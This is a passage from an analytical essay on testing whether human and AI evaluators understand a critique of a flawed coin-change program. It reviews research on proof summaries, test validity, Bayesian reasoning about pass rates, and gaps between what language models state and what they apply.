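Davies (2019), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, tested whether a summary alone could measure how well a student understood a proof. He asked students to summarise a proof in 40 words or fewer, with the proof in front of them. People with mathematics degrees, most of them doctoral students or academics, then compared the summaries two at a time and picked the better one, typically in 10 to 25 seconds. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each summary.

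The judges were consistent, with the reliability of the scores between 0.86 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So although the programming researchers disagreed about what an answer was worth, markers can agree quite well when they only have to say which of two answers is better. This is some evidence against the objection that explanations are too subjective to use as a test.

It is less clear that the scores measured understanding. Davies compared them with the students' results on 12-question multiple-choice tests about the same three proofs. One was the argument about primes. Another showed that the numbers between 0 and 1 can't all be put into a list, even an infinite one. The third showed that every third Fibonacci number is even (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it).

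| Proof | Students | Correlation between summary and test | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers between 0 and 1 | 143 | 0.25 | yes |
| Infinitely many primes | 82 | 0.23 | not after correction for multiple comparisons |
| Fibonacci, small study | 39 | 0.09 | no |
| Fibonacci, larger study | 68 | 0.34 | yes |

These correlations are weak. Even the highest, 0.34, means that the summaries account for only about 12% of the variation in test scores. This is partly because the test questions were not very consistent with one another, and noise in a test lowers its correlation with everything else. The usual correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the larger Fibonacci study, that gives 0.34 / √(0.87 × 0.75), or about 0.42. The true figure may be higher, since 0.87 measures only the judges' consistency, not whether a student would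 write an equally good summary the next day. But it would have to be much higher before a tester could use a summary in place of the test.

The judges seem to have rewarded the right things, at least for one proof. In *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2020) found that high-scoring summaries mentioned the proof's logical structure and the mechanism by which it reached a contradiction. This is encouraging for anyone who wants markers to look for the mechanism of a flaw. But for *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, Davies and Jones (2021) interviewed mathematicians about their choices and found that the judges often applied the conventions of proof-writing. That would disadvantage a student who understands a proof but writes clumsily.

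The summaries of the primes proof had another problem. About a quarter of the students (22 out of 82) described a different contradiction from the one in the proof they were given. Davies suggests that some of them were remembering another version of this famous proof. The judges didn't consistently mark these students down. Similarly, an evaluator who already knows that greedy methods can fail could give a good explanation of the flaw in the coin program without relying on the critique or the code.

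### Is understanding proofs a single ability?

Davies also argues that understanding proofs is a single ability, at least in early undergraduate mathematics, so a student who understands one proof will probably understand another. If he is right, this helps the case for explanation, because a tester could then choose whichever task was most convenient.

Davies's evidence comes from 64 students who took a multiple-choice test and wrote a summary for the primes proof and, four weeks later, for the Fibonacci proof. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.63, and their scores on the two summaries at 0.39. The Fibonacci summaries also predicted results on the primes test, with a correlation of 0.35, but the primes summaries didn't significantly predict results on the Fibonacci test. Davies adds that scores from pairwise comparison are often related whatever the tasks are about.

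The multiple-choice tests fit his argument well. After the same correction for noise, the correlation between them rises from 0.63 to about 0.90, so they were measuring nearly the same thing. The summaries fit it less well, because their corrected correlation with the tests is 0.42, and it should also be close to 1 if both measured one ability. Whether the student was summarising or answering questions made more difference than which proof the student had read.

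In the same data, the Fibonacci summaries predicted scores on the primes test (0.35) just as well as scores on the Fibonacci test (0.34). A single general ability would produce this pattern. A tester needs to know whether an evaluator understood a particular flaw, but a good summary may only show that the evaluator usually understands things.

### When the evaluator has already read the explanation

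All these correlations come from comparing students with one another. Similarly, a vocabulary test predicts how well children read because those who know more words tend to read better, but it would stop working if the teacher handed out the answers first. An evaluator who has just read a critique has already been given the answers, so the correlation between explaining and tracing among students is little evidence of whether this evaluator's explanation is a sign of understanding.

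The students in the programming studies had code but no explanation, so they had to work one out themselves. Davies's students were closer to the evaluator's position, because a proof contains its own reasoning and they could look at it as they wrote. Their explanations were also the ones that were only weakly related to the other test. This is suggestive at best, since the subjects and the tests were so different.

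A direct experiment would be simple. A teacher could tell half of a class only that a program is wrong and give the other half a full critique. Both halves would explain the flaw and then predict where the program fails. If good explanations went with good predictions only in the first half, copying from the critique would be the likely reason. None of the studies described here made this comparison. The experiment would be worth running with language models too, because they have learned from huge numbers of written explanations, and the link between explaining and predicting found in students may not hold for them.

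Supporters of explanation can avoid much of the problem by withholding the critic's reason. The critic would say only that the program fails on 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4, and the evaluator would have to say why. An evaluator who answers that the program can't take back the 4 hasn't copied that answer from the critic, although they may have learned it from a textbook. But the evaluator has to work without the help the critique was supposed to provide, and weak evaluators need that help most. A tester could partly restore that help by revealing the critic's reason after the evaluator answers but before asking for a verdict.

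## The case that no single task shows understanding

An evaluator who correctly explains a failure may have taken the explanation from a textbook, even when the critic withholds the reason. Specialists in educational and psychological measurement expect this problem with every task. They hold that a test result supports a conclusion only together with an argument about what else could have produced the result.

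### From a score to a conclusion

Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument that leads from the score, through a chain of assumptions, to a statement or decision about a person. In his example, a college uses an algebra test to decide whether new students start with calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course works. If the course teaches nothing, sending students to it is a mistake even when every score is accurate.

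Suppose an evaluator shows that the coin program fails on 10 with coins of 1, 5 and 6, and the tester decides to trust the evaluator's verdict on the program. That decision rests on at least four assumptions:

- the program really does use too many coins on this input;
- it does so because of the flaw in the critique, not because of another bug;
- the evaluator found the input by seeing how the flaw works, not by remembering it or stumbling on it;
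- evaluators who see how the flaw works give better verdicts.

A computer can quickly check the first assumption, but it can't check the third or fourth by running the program. Kane warns that testers without clear guidance tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get and, at worst, treat it as the whole answer. Testers could easily do this with failing inputs.

Robert Mislevy (2003), in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment*, diagrams assessment arguments with a branch marked "unless". For example, Sue solves a logic puzzle, so she is good at analytical reasoning, unless she guessed. A guess is more likely if she spent less than ten seconds on the puzzle. Mislevy says no single performance is conclusive, which is why most tests contain several questions.

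His subtraction example shows what the extra questions are for. A child correctly answers 885 − 221 with 664, but wrongly answers 821 − 285 with 664, 63 − 15 with 52 and 17 − 9 with 12. In every column, the child takes the smaller digit from the larger, which happens to work in the first problem. This mistake is clear from the four answers together but not from the first alone.

Kane's approach doesn't itself require several tasks, though. He quotes professional standards from 1985 under which one solid line of evidence is better than many doubtful ones. If a tester could rule out every other explanation for a pass, one task would be enough. The case for several tasks therefore depends on how hard it is to rule out those explanations for each check.

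### Too narrow and too broad

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides threats to a test's validity into two kinds. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where the test is too broad and the score partly depends on something else. He says that both are present in all assessments.

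The "something else" can raise or lower scores. Difficult wording in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science. In a sight-reading exam, a musician who has already practised the piece scores too high. Both threats apply to each of the four checks.

| Check | What it can leave out | What can help someone who doesn't understand | What can hinder someone who does |
|---|---|---|---|
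| Restatement | Working out what happens in a new case | The wording of the critique | Weak writing |
| Prediction | Saying why the program fails | A shortcut that fits the chosen cases | Slips in arithmetic |
| Construction | Recognising where the program works | A memorised example, or trial and error | Failing inputs that are hard to find |
| Transfer | The details of the original program | A telltale word such as "greedy" | An unfamiliar subject |

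Fixing one weakness in the table often makes another worse. Banning coins with consecutive values blocks the memorised recipe but also makes a valid answer harder to find. A strict time limit on a prediction task discourages brute force but also disadvantages people who are slow at arithmetic.

Testers may also disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers wanted to assess. Similarly, a company hiring people to find bugs might value an applicant who breaks programs by trial and error with odd inputs, but a tester checking whether an evaluator understood a particular critique would have to treat that skill as irrelevant.

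Researchers find out what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent evidence) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant evidence). The discriminant evidence was weak for the summaries of the Fibonacci proof in Davies's study, because they predicted scores on the test about primes as well as they predicted scores on the test about the Fibonacci proof.

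The same standards apply to AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends attending to construct validity in benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning, but benchmark developers have often neglected it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. For slightly less than half, the developers reported neither a rationale nor evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

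*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) reasonably objects that Messick and Kane's approach is too broad to give researchers much help in saying what an ability like reasoning is. "Consider what else could have produced this score" is good advice, but a tester can't follow it without first deciding what understanding a flaw involves. That decision is fairly easy for the coin program, because there is a definite answer to when it fails and why, but it will be harder for a vague critique of a long argument.

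### What a pass or a fail is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change a tester's mind. The tester starts with the odds that the evaluator understands the flaw and, after a pass, multiplies them by the pass rate among people who understand it divided by the pass rate among people who don't. After a fail, the tester uses the two failure rates instead.

The pass rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Before the check, the evaluator is as likely to understand the flaw as not.

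| Check | Pass rate if they understand (invented) | Pass rate if they don't (invented) | Probability of understanding after a pass | Probability of understanding after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Prediction | 85% | 10% | 89% | 14% |
| Construction | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

In a hypothetical group of 200 evaluators, half understand the flaw. On the prediction task, 85 of those who understand it pass, and so do 10 of those who don't. Of the 95 passes, 85 (89%) come from evaluators who understand the flaw.

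Passing the construction task is the strongest evidence of understanding in the table, but failing it is the weakest evidence against understanding. Of the 135 evaluators who fail, 40 understand the flaw but can't find an example, so a tester who treats failure as proof of ignorance will often be wrong.

Restatement has the opposite pattern. A pass barely moves the probability of understanding from 50%, but a fail lowers it to 14%, the same as failing the prediction task. Someone who can't repeat the critique probably hasn't understood it. The drawback is that only 35 of the 200 people fail, compared with 105 on the prediction task.

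Doctors use the same arithmetic for medical tests. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual guide that a positive result is strong evidence if it is more than ten times as likely in people with the condition as in people without it. The invented ratios are 12 for construction, 8.5 for prediction and 1.4 for restatement. Real tests can have even lower ratios. A physical test for one kind of shoulder tear is positive in 66% of people who have the tear and 64% of people who don't, so a positive result is almost no evidence of the tear.

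Baeyens and colleagues mainly criticize two rules that doctors learn, that a positive result on a highly specific test rules a disease in and that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules it out. Both rules can mislead because the probability of disease also depends on how common the disease is, and the same applies to tests of understanding. If a critique is so difficult that only one evaluator in ten understands it, passing the construction task raises the probability that an evaluator understands it to just 57%. If nine in ten understand it, an evaluator who fails the restatement task still has a 60% chance of understanding it. A failed restatement therefore rules out understanding only when the tester already had reason to doubt it.

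### Different pass rates, different ranking

A small change in one pass rate would reverse the order of construction and prediction in the first table. If just over 7% of people who don't understand the flaw passed the construction task, rather than 5%, a pass on the prediction task would be the better evidence of understanding. A somewhat larger change in the conditions reverses the whole ranking. That example again uses invented numbers and assumes an even chance, before the test, that the person understands the flaw.

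| Check | Conditions | Pass rate if they understand (invented) | Pass rate if they don't (invented) | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The critic withholds the reason | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Prediction | A shortcut fits most of the cases | 85% | 50% | 63% |
| Construction | The marker accepts a well-known example | 60% | 40% | 60% |

This undermines any general claim that one type of task is better than another. Those who favour use and those who favour explanation could both be right about the versions they have in mind. The task in the first row is more demanding than ordinary restatement. Settling the matter for a particular task requires measuring the pass rates.

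In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests in which people do office work with an AI assistant. A candidate with no skill may pass such a test by pasting the task into the assistant and submitting its reply. The researchers call the success rate of the best no-skill method the task's "AI floor", which corresponds to the pass rate among people who don't understand the flaw. They estimate it before any candidate takes the test by having the AI attempt the task many times without a skilled person.

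Their calculations show how little a quick trial can establish. If five attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 45%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and telling 5% from 8% would take hundreds of attempts.

The result also depends on which shortcut a question is tested against. Ten of Peh and colleagues' 16 questions held up against simply copying the submitted work, but only three of those ten held up in every condition against the strongest shortcuts they could devise. The researchers work for the institute that is developing the test commercially, but this result counts against their questions, so it is fairly credible. However, it comes from simulated candidates and a single AI model.

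A tester could adapt the method to AI evaluators by showing a model the critique but not the code. If the model passes, the task doesn't require it to follow the code. The pass rate among evaluators who do understand is harder to measure, because the tester needs another way to identify them. Medical researchers face this problem when even the best available test for a disease makes mistakes, and they have developed statistical corrections that rely on assumptions of their own.

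### When two passes count as one

Giving the evaluator two tasks seems an easy way to get stronger evidence. With the original invented numbers, a pass on prediction multiplies the odds of understanding by 8.5 and a pass on construction multiplies them by 12. Passing both would multiply the odds by 102, giving a 99% probability of understanding.

But the multiplication is valid only if the two results are independent within each group. Among people who don't understand the flaw, those who pass the first task must be no more likely to pass the second than those who fail the first, and the same must hold among people who do understand. This can easily be false. Suppose a popular web page explains that with coins of 1, 3 and 4 the program fails on 6 and every fourth amount after that. A reader of the page could predict the failures and submit one as a counterexample without knowing why they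 happen. Someone skilled at tracing code could also pass both tasks.

In the worst case, everyone who passes the construction task would also pass the prediction task, whether or not they understand. Then 60% of those who understand and 5% of those who don't would pass both, the same as for construction alone, so the probability would stay at 92%. The tester who multiplied would put the chance of being wrong at about 1 in 100, when it was really 1 in 13.

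Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same difficulty with medical tests. Studies often report only how accurate each test is by itself, which isn't enough to work out how accurate two tests are together. Peh and colleagues explain test designers' rule of thumb that several questions about one case should usually count as a single unit, because whatever helps or confuses a person on one question will affect the others. Prediction, construction and restatement tasks about the same coin program would form one such unit.

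So a second task helps most when it has a different weakness from the first. An evaluator could pass two construction tasks by trial and error. If the evaluator has to submit a failing input and then explain why it fails, trial and error will only help find the input, and copying the critique won't produce one. Peh and colleagues combine tasks in this way. After a candidate submits work, they switch off the AI and ask the candidate about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even if the work is wrong. This distinguishes people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted.

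### The cost of several tasks

The practical reply is that evaluators don't have time for several tasks. If people checked 1,000 of the code changes that OpenAI's AI reviewer handles each day, and each check of understanding took five minutes, the checks would take 83 hours a day. Messick recognises that long tasks let a tester examine one thing in depth but leave less time to cover others, which is a version of the same problem. Someone who makes this reply can add that a check only has to be better evidence of understanding than restatement, which people would otherwise rely on, even if it isn't conclusive.

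The invented numbers support the reply. Among the same 200 evaluators, a tester who trusts exactly those who pass the restatement misjudges 75. Switching to the prediction task reduces the errors to 25. Adding the construction task and accepting a pass on either one reduces them only to about 20, even if the results are independent. In the worst case described above, the second task makes no difference.

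Adding a task can even make the test less accurate. If the tester requires two passes, almost nobody who doesn't understand gets through, but 49 of the 100 who do understand fail, and the number of mistakes rises to about 50. That is worthwhile only if trusting someone who doesn't understand is at least 3.6 times as bad as dismissing someone who does. It may well be, for instance when the evaluator's verdict decides whether code for a medical device goes into use. For routine changes, one good prediction task seems better, if the tester has checked that shortcuts don't work on it.

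A tester who wants evaluators to pass both tasks can save time by giving the second task only to those who pass the first. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of latent tuberculosis, where one strategy is to offer everyone a skin test and give a second test only to those who test positive. If the prediction task came first, 95 of the 200 evaluators would go on to the construction task. The 15 who understood the flaw but failed the prediction task would not take it.

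## Whether those who can state a flaw fail to use it

The case for prediction, construction and transfer tasks depends on whether some evaluators can state a flaw correctly but can't use it. If everyone who could state a flaw could also use it, asking for a restatement would be just as good a test, and quicker. The closest evidence comes from experiments on textbook passages, proofs, definitions and code. None of these experiments had people restate a critique and then use it, so they provide only indirect evidence about evaluators.

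### Remembering a text and reasoning from it

Walter Kintsch, whose theory separates memory for a text from a model of the situation it describes, also looked for ways to improve one without the other. In 1987 he and Suzanne Mannes had students study an outline of background material before reading an article. Some outlines were organised like the article, and others arranged the same material differently. Students with the matching outline remembered the article better and wrote better summaries, but those with the mismatched outline were better at judging what followed from the article and at solving difficult new problems. A likely reason is that they had to work out for themselves how the article fitted what they had just studied.

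In 1996, Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues tested school students on four versions of a science text. Some versions spelled out the links between sentences and topics, while others left readers to fill them in. Students who knew little about the subject did best with everything spelled out, but those who knew more did better with the version that left gaps. The more knowledgeable students benefited mainly on questions that required inference or problem-solving and on a keyword-sorting task. They didn't show the same benefit on recall.

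These differences between group averages show that recall and inference can move in opposite directions. They don't show how many readers could repeat the text but failed to reason from it, which a tester would want to know. They do suggest that a well-organised critique could help an evaluator restate a flaw without helping it predict failures. Deliberately leaving gaps in the critique would be a risky remedy, though, because weak evaluators probably resemble the students who needed everything spelled out.

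### A proof with its summary at the top

Mathematics students showed the same pattern, but more weakly. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested Uri Leron's 1983 proof format, which opens with a summary of the main ideas and fills in the details at lower levels. Each of the 300 students, recruited from 50 top-ranked American mathematics departments, read one proof in either this format or the usual line-by-line one, then answered questions without looking back at it.

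One proof showed that zero is the only solution of the equation *x*³ + 5*x* = 3*x*² + sin *x*. The other showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

| Question | Proof | Read the linear version | Read the structured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | Equation | 63% | 76% |
| | Primes | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to a new case | Equation | 61% | 53% |
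| | Primes | 45% | 38% |
| Justify a step | Equation (two questions) | 85% | 84% |
| | Primes | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram | Equation | 69% | 78% |
| Apply the proof to an example | Primes | 91% | 63% |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant: the 13-point gain on the equation summary (p = 0.043) and the 28-point loss on the primes example. The gain on the summary is weak evidence, because there were nine questions and no correction for multiple comparisons. The students also only had to choose between two summaries, which is easier than writing one.

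The loss on the example looks more impressive, but the question may have favoured the linear version. Students had to suppose that 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only primes of the relevant kind, then choose the option that illustrated the proof's main steps. One option followed the linear proof almost line by line. Another factored 5,855, the number the proof constructs, into 5 and 1,171, and noted that 1,171 is of the relevant kind. According to the structured version's summary, the proof produces a prime of this kind that isn't on the list, so its readers had some reason to pick that option. If Fuller and colleagues accepted only the line-by-line option, as seems likely, part of the 28 points reflects which version the students had read.

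The results show more clearly that the students' own impressions of their understanding were unreliable. Between 72% and 75% of each group said they understood the equation proof fully, yet only a little over half of all its readers could answer the transfer question.

### Potemkin understanding

The best-known evidence about AI models comes from Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first argue that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

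To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that the only *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S* is *f*\* itself. Therefore, only a person who understands the concept can answer all of the questions correctly.

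For the flaw in the coin program, the human misconceptions might include "it fails whenever it pays out two or more 1s". A keystone set would then need a case that this rule gets wrong, such as 8 with coins of 1, 5 and 6. But the guarantee covers only misconceptions that people have. A language model could have one that no person has, answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built.

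In their main experiment, the keystone was a definition. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

- classification, in which the model judged whether an example fits the concept;
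- generation, in which it produced an example under extra constraints;
- editing, in which it changed an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

Generation is close to a construction task, and classification resembles the part of a prediction task where the evaluator identifies which cases fail. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. In one failure, GPT-4o correctly stated the triangle inequality, that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, although 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

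### What a failure rate of 0.55 means

The models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 55% because they double the error rate, so that random guessing, which gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, scores 1. The generation and editing figures are ordinary error rates, so the models had their lowest error rate on classification, even though its reported figure is the highest.

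Doubling the error rate is reasonable if a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its error rate is then (1 − *k*)/2, and doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the share of questions it guessed. On that assumption, the models guessed more than half the time. The criticism is that doubling makes the failures look larger and puts figures that mean different things side by side. The table's caption describes all of them as percentages of wrong answers. Giving the plain error rate next to the adjusted one would have avoided the confusion.

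The plain error rates also vary a lot by subject. These are simple averages over the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Despite the 71%, the models seem to have had some grasp of game theory, since they classified its examples better than those from either of the other subjects. The generation tasks were hard. One asked for a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy uses particular probabilities, which requires some algebra, and another asked for a payoff table with no repeated numbers. A student who understood the concept might well fail these without a pencil, so some of the failures are probably false fails.

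The psychology questions have a different weakness, which is that whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias is often debatable. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. Even in the literary results, the cleanest of the three, models got more than a quarter of the classification questions wrong after giving a correct definition.

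Mancoridis and colleagues also examined whether the models had a consistent misunderstanding or no settled understanding at all. Nine models produced examples and non-examples of the concepts, then each classified its own output in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, in about 1.5%. A consistent misunderstanding can't explain GPT-4o's contradictions. But o3-mini's consistency doesn't show that it was right, because a model could apply the same wrong idea of a concept both times.

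### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the paper. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus, but they never gave people the same questions. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, they cite mistakes that a person supposedly wouldn't make, but they selected those examples for that purpose. People can also memorise a definition for an exam and then get stuck on the first problem.

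Nearly all the students who explained code well in Lister and colleagues' exam could also trace it, which gives some support to the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. But the students had worked out their explanations themselves, whereas people often learn definitions by heart. A definition is therefore closer than those explanations to a critique that an evaluator has just read.

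The missing human results matter less for testing evaluators than for comparing models with people. If models can state a concept correctly and then fail to use it, that justifies testing whether AI evaluators can use a concept, even if people fail just as often. A more serious problem for a tester is that the paper's definition of a potemkin requires only one wrong answer, which could be a slip by an evaluator who understands the concept.

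Slips also make one of the paper's follow-up analyses hard to interpret. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a definition plus a few correct classifications would be a better keystone, and found that the extra questions helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

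### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors are far more capable. Several later studies measure something similar, though they don't repeat the experiment exactly.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge individual cases against a rule with how well they list the acceptable cases. In the coin example, judging would mean deciding whether the program fails on 10, and listing would mean giving every amount up to 30 on which it fails. On the simplest algorithmic problems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. Their listing scores were lower, by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.08 for Opus, and both models had a large gap on code. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. Letting models reason closed the gap where they could execute the rule step by step, so a tester who sees this kind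 of failure should first check whether the evaluator was allowed to reason.

Mancoridis returned to the question of consistency with Hitzig in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.89 for agreement with their own valid examples and 0.67 for agreement with their own invalid ones. The average, 0.78, is the same as the nine older models' score on their own examples. The mix of models and concepts had changed, so the equal scores don't rule out progress, but they don't clearly show it either. In a medical test, the more consistent models also repeated more of the errors that doctors had confirmed, so self-consistency is a poor substitute for correctness.

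Two other studies suggest that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small open models on short stories about people. A typical story might involve a shopper picking up a sealed tin of food that has gone bad. One question asks whether the shopper knows about the food, and another asks whether the shopper will pay for the tin or complain. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

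A score that far below chance means the model was making a systematic error. When the researchers reminded it of the character's state of mind, its accuracy rose to 63.2%. So for some evaluators, a failed prediction may only mean that they didn't apply what they knew. But improvement on one task didn't always carry over to another. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama examples with answers instead, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, while its accuracy at evaluating the characters' actions fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

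*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) includes an even plainer example, from an AI agent playing poker. The agent wrote down a rule to raise if its estimated chance of winning exceeded a certain threshold by more than 0.05. It put its chance at 0.42 and the threshold at 0.167, then declined to raise because its hand had only "marginal strength". An evaluator could likewise restate a critique, including exactly when the program fails, and still pass the program because the failure seems minor. Misapplied rules were only one of three comparable sources of error in that study, so the example doesn't represent all of the agent's mistakes.

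Familiar examples can hide the fact that an evaluator can state a flaw but can't apply that statement to new cases. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models could reproduce solutions to well-known puzzles but rarely adjusted their reasoning when the researchers changed a puzzle slightly. Similarly, an evaluator might correctly explain why the coin program fails on 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4, then give the same explanation for a set of coins on which the program works.

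### Right actions without right descriptions

Some evidence shows people and models doing the right thing without being able to explain it, but *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found the reverse in GPT-4.1-mini. The study had models compete as sellers in a simulated market and scored both their descriptions of a good strategy and their actions. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases.

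Equal rates don't mean that the same cases succeeded on both measures. If the paper's gap figures count the cases with a correct description and a wrong action, which fits the arithmetic in every condition, GPT-5-mini's 135 cases divide as follows:

| | Acted correctly | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Described correctly | 8 | 28 |
| Described wrongly | 12 | 87 |

Most of the evaluator's correct descriptions came with a wrong action, and most of its correct actions came with a wrong description. The total numbers of correct descriptions and correct actions would not show either pattern.

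Programming students show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023), Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen had engineering students write a program that calculates average rainfall and ignores invalid inputs. Nearly all of the 291 students in the analysis submitted a program that passed every test. Software then generated two or three simple multiple-choice questions about each student's code, and 27% of the students got at least one wrong.

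The details are milder than that figure, which has attracted attention as a sign that students don't understand their own programs. The 79 students who made a mistake gave 88 wrong answers, so at least 70 missed only one question. One question asked which of several words in the program were variable names. The 42 students who got it wrong did no worse in the course than the others, so it may have tested vocabulary more than understanding. Another question asked which line could send the program to its error-handling section. Most of the wrong answers named the line that opens the protected block, and in 24 cases the correct line was the next one.

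The questions about error handling and about a line's purpose are better evidence, because students who missed them earned noticeably fewer points in the course. At most 46 students, or 16%, got either of these wrong. In earlier studies that Lehtinen and colleagues describe, the hardest questions were about what a program does when it runs. In one of them, students correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the text of their own code but fewer than half of those about its execution. Execution questions are close to prediction tasks, so a person who constructs something that works may still be unable to predict what it does.

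AI assistants make this gap easier to produce. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without help and then with GitHub Copilot, which writes code on request. After each half-hour session, the students answered eight questions about the application, including what would happen if someone removed a particular piece of code. Their programs passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student's program passed nine tests, but the student scored zero on the questions about removing code.

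With only 15 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in comprehension in either direction. The Copilot session also always came second. Qiao and colleagues argue that the lack of improvement is more telling because the students' growing familiarity with the application should have raised their scores. That is fair, although the students may also have been tired by the end of a session that lasted nearly two hours. The study does establish that a large rise in working code can occur without a matching rise in understanding.

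The students' comprehension seemed to depend on how they used Copilot. Those who scored above the middle on comprehension went back to look at the code after writing some of it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The others spent nearly three times as much of their session reading Copilot's replies. The students with better comprehension may already have been better programmers. Still, the difference between the two groups resembles the one between Elasky and colleagues' AI judges when they checked a program themselves and when they relied on the critic.

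### How large the gap is likely to be for an evaluator

The gap between stating and using is real, but its size depends on where the statement came from. It was small among Lister and colleagues' students. It is probably larger for an evaluator who has just read a critique, because the experiments with outlines and gappy texts suggest that good recall is the weakest evidence of inference when readers haven't had to work anything out. Those experiments don't give a percentage for the gap.

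For AI evaluators the evidence is more direct, and it supports asking for more than a restatement. Models from 2024 and early 2025 failed between a quarter and two fifths of the tasks that used a concept they had just defined correctly. Some of those tasks were unfair, and newer models do much better when they can reason through a rule. A frontier model with reasoning on may show hardly any gap between stating a flaw and using it on something as simple as the coin program. It would be unwise to assume the same for a critique of a thousand lines of code, and a tester can check by asking the model to predict what the code does.

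## Whether a failing input can be found without understanding the flaw

Asking for predictions or failing inputs is a useful test of understanding only if people who don't understand the flaw usually get them wrong. An evaluator without that understanding can still get them right by guessing, trying inputs that programs often mishandle, searching at random, changing the numbers in the critic's example, or passing the task to an AI tool. How often these methods work depends heavily on what the tester asks for.

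### Guessing

Yes-or-no predictions are the easiest to guess, especially when one answer is more common. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the coin program is correct for 76 of the amounts from 1 to 100, so an evaluator who says "correct" every time scores 76%. A tester can prevent such a high score by including as many failures as successes, or by asking which coins the program pays.

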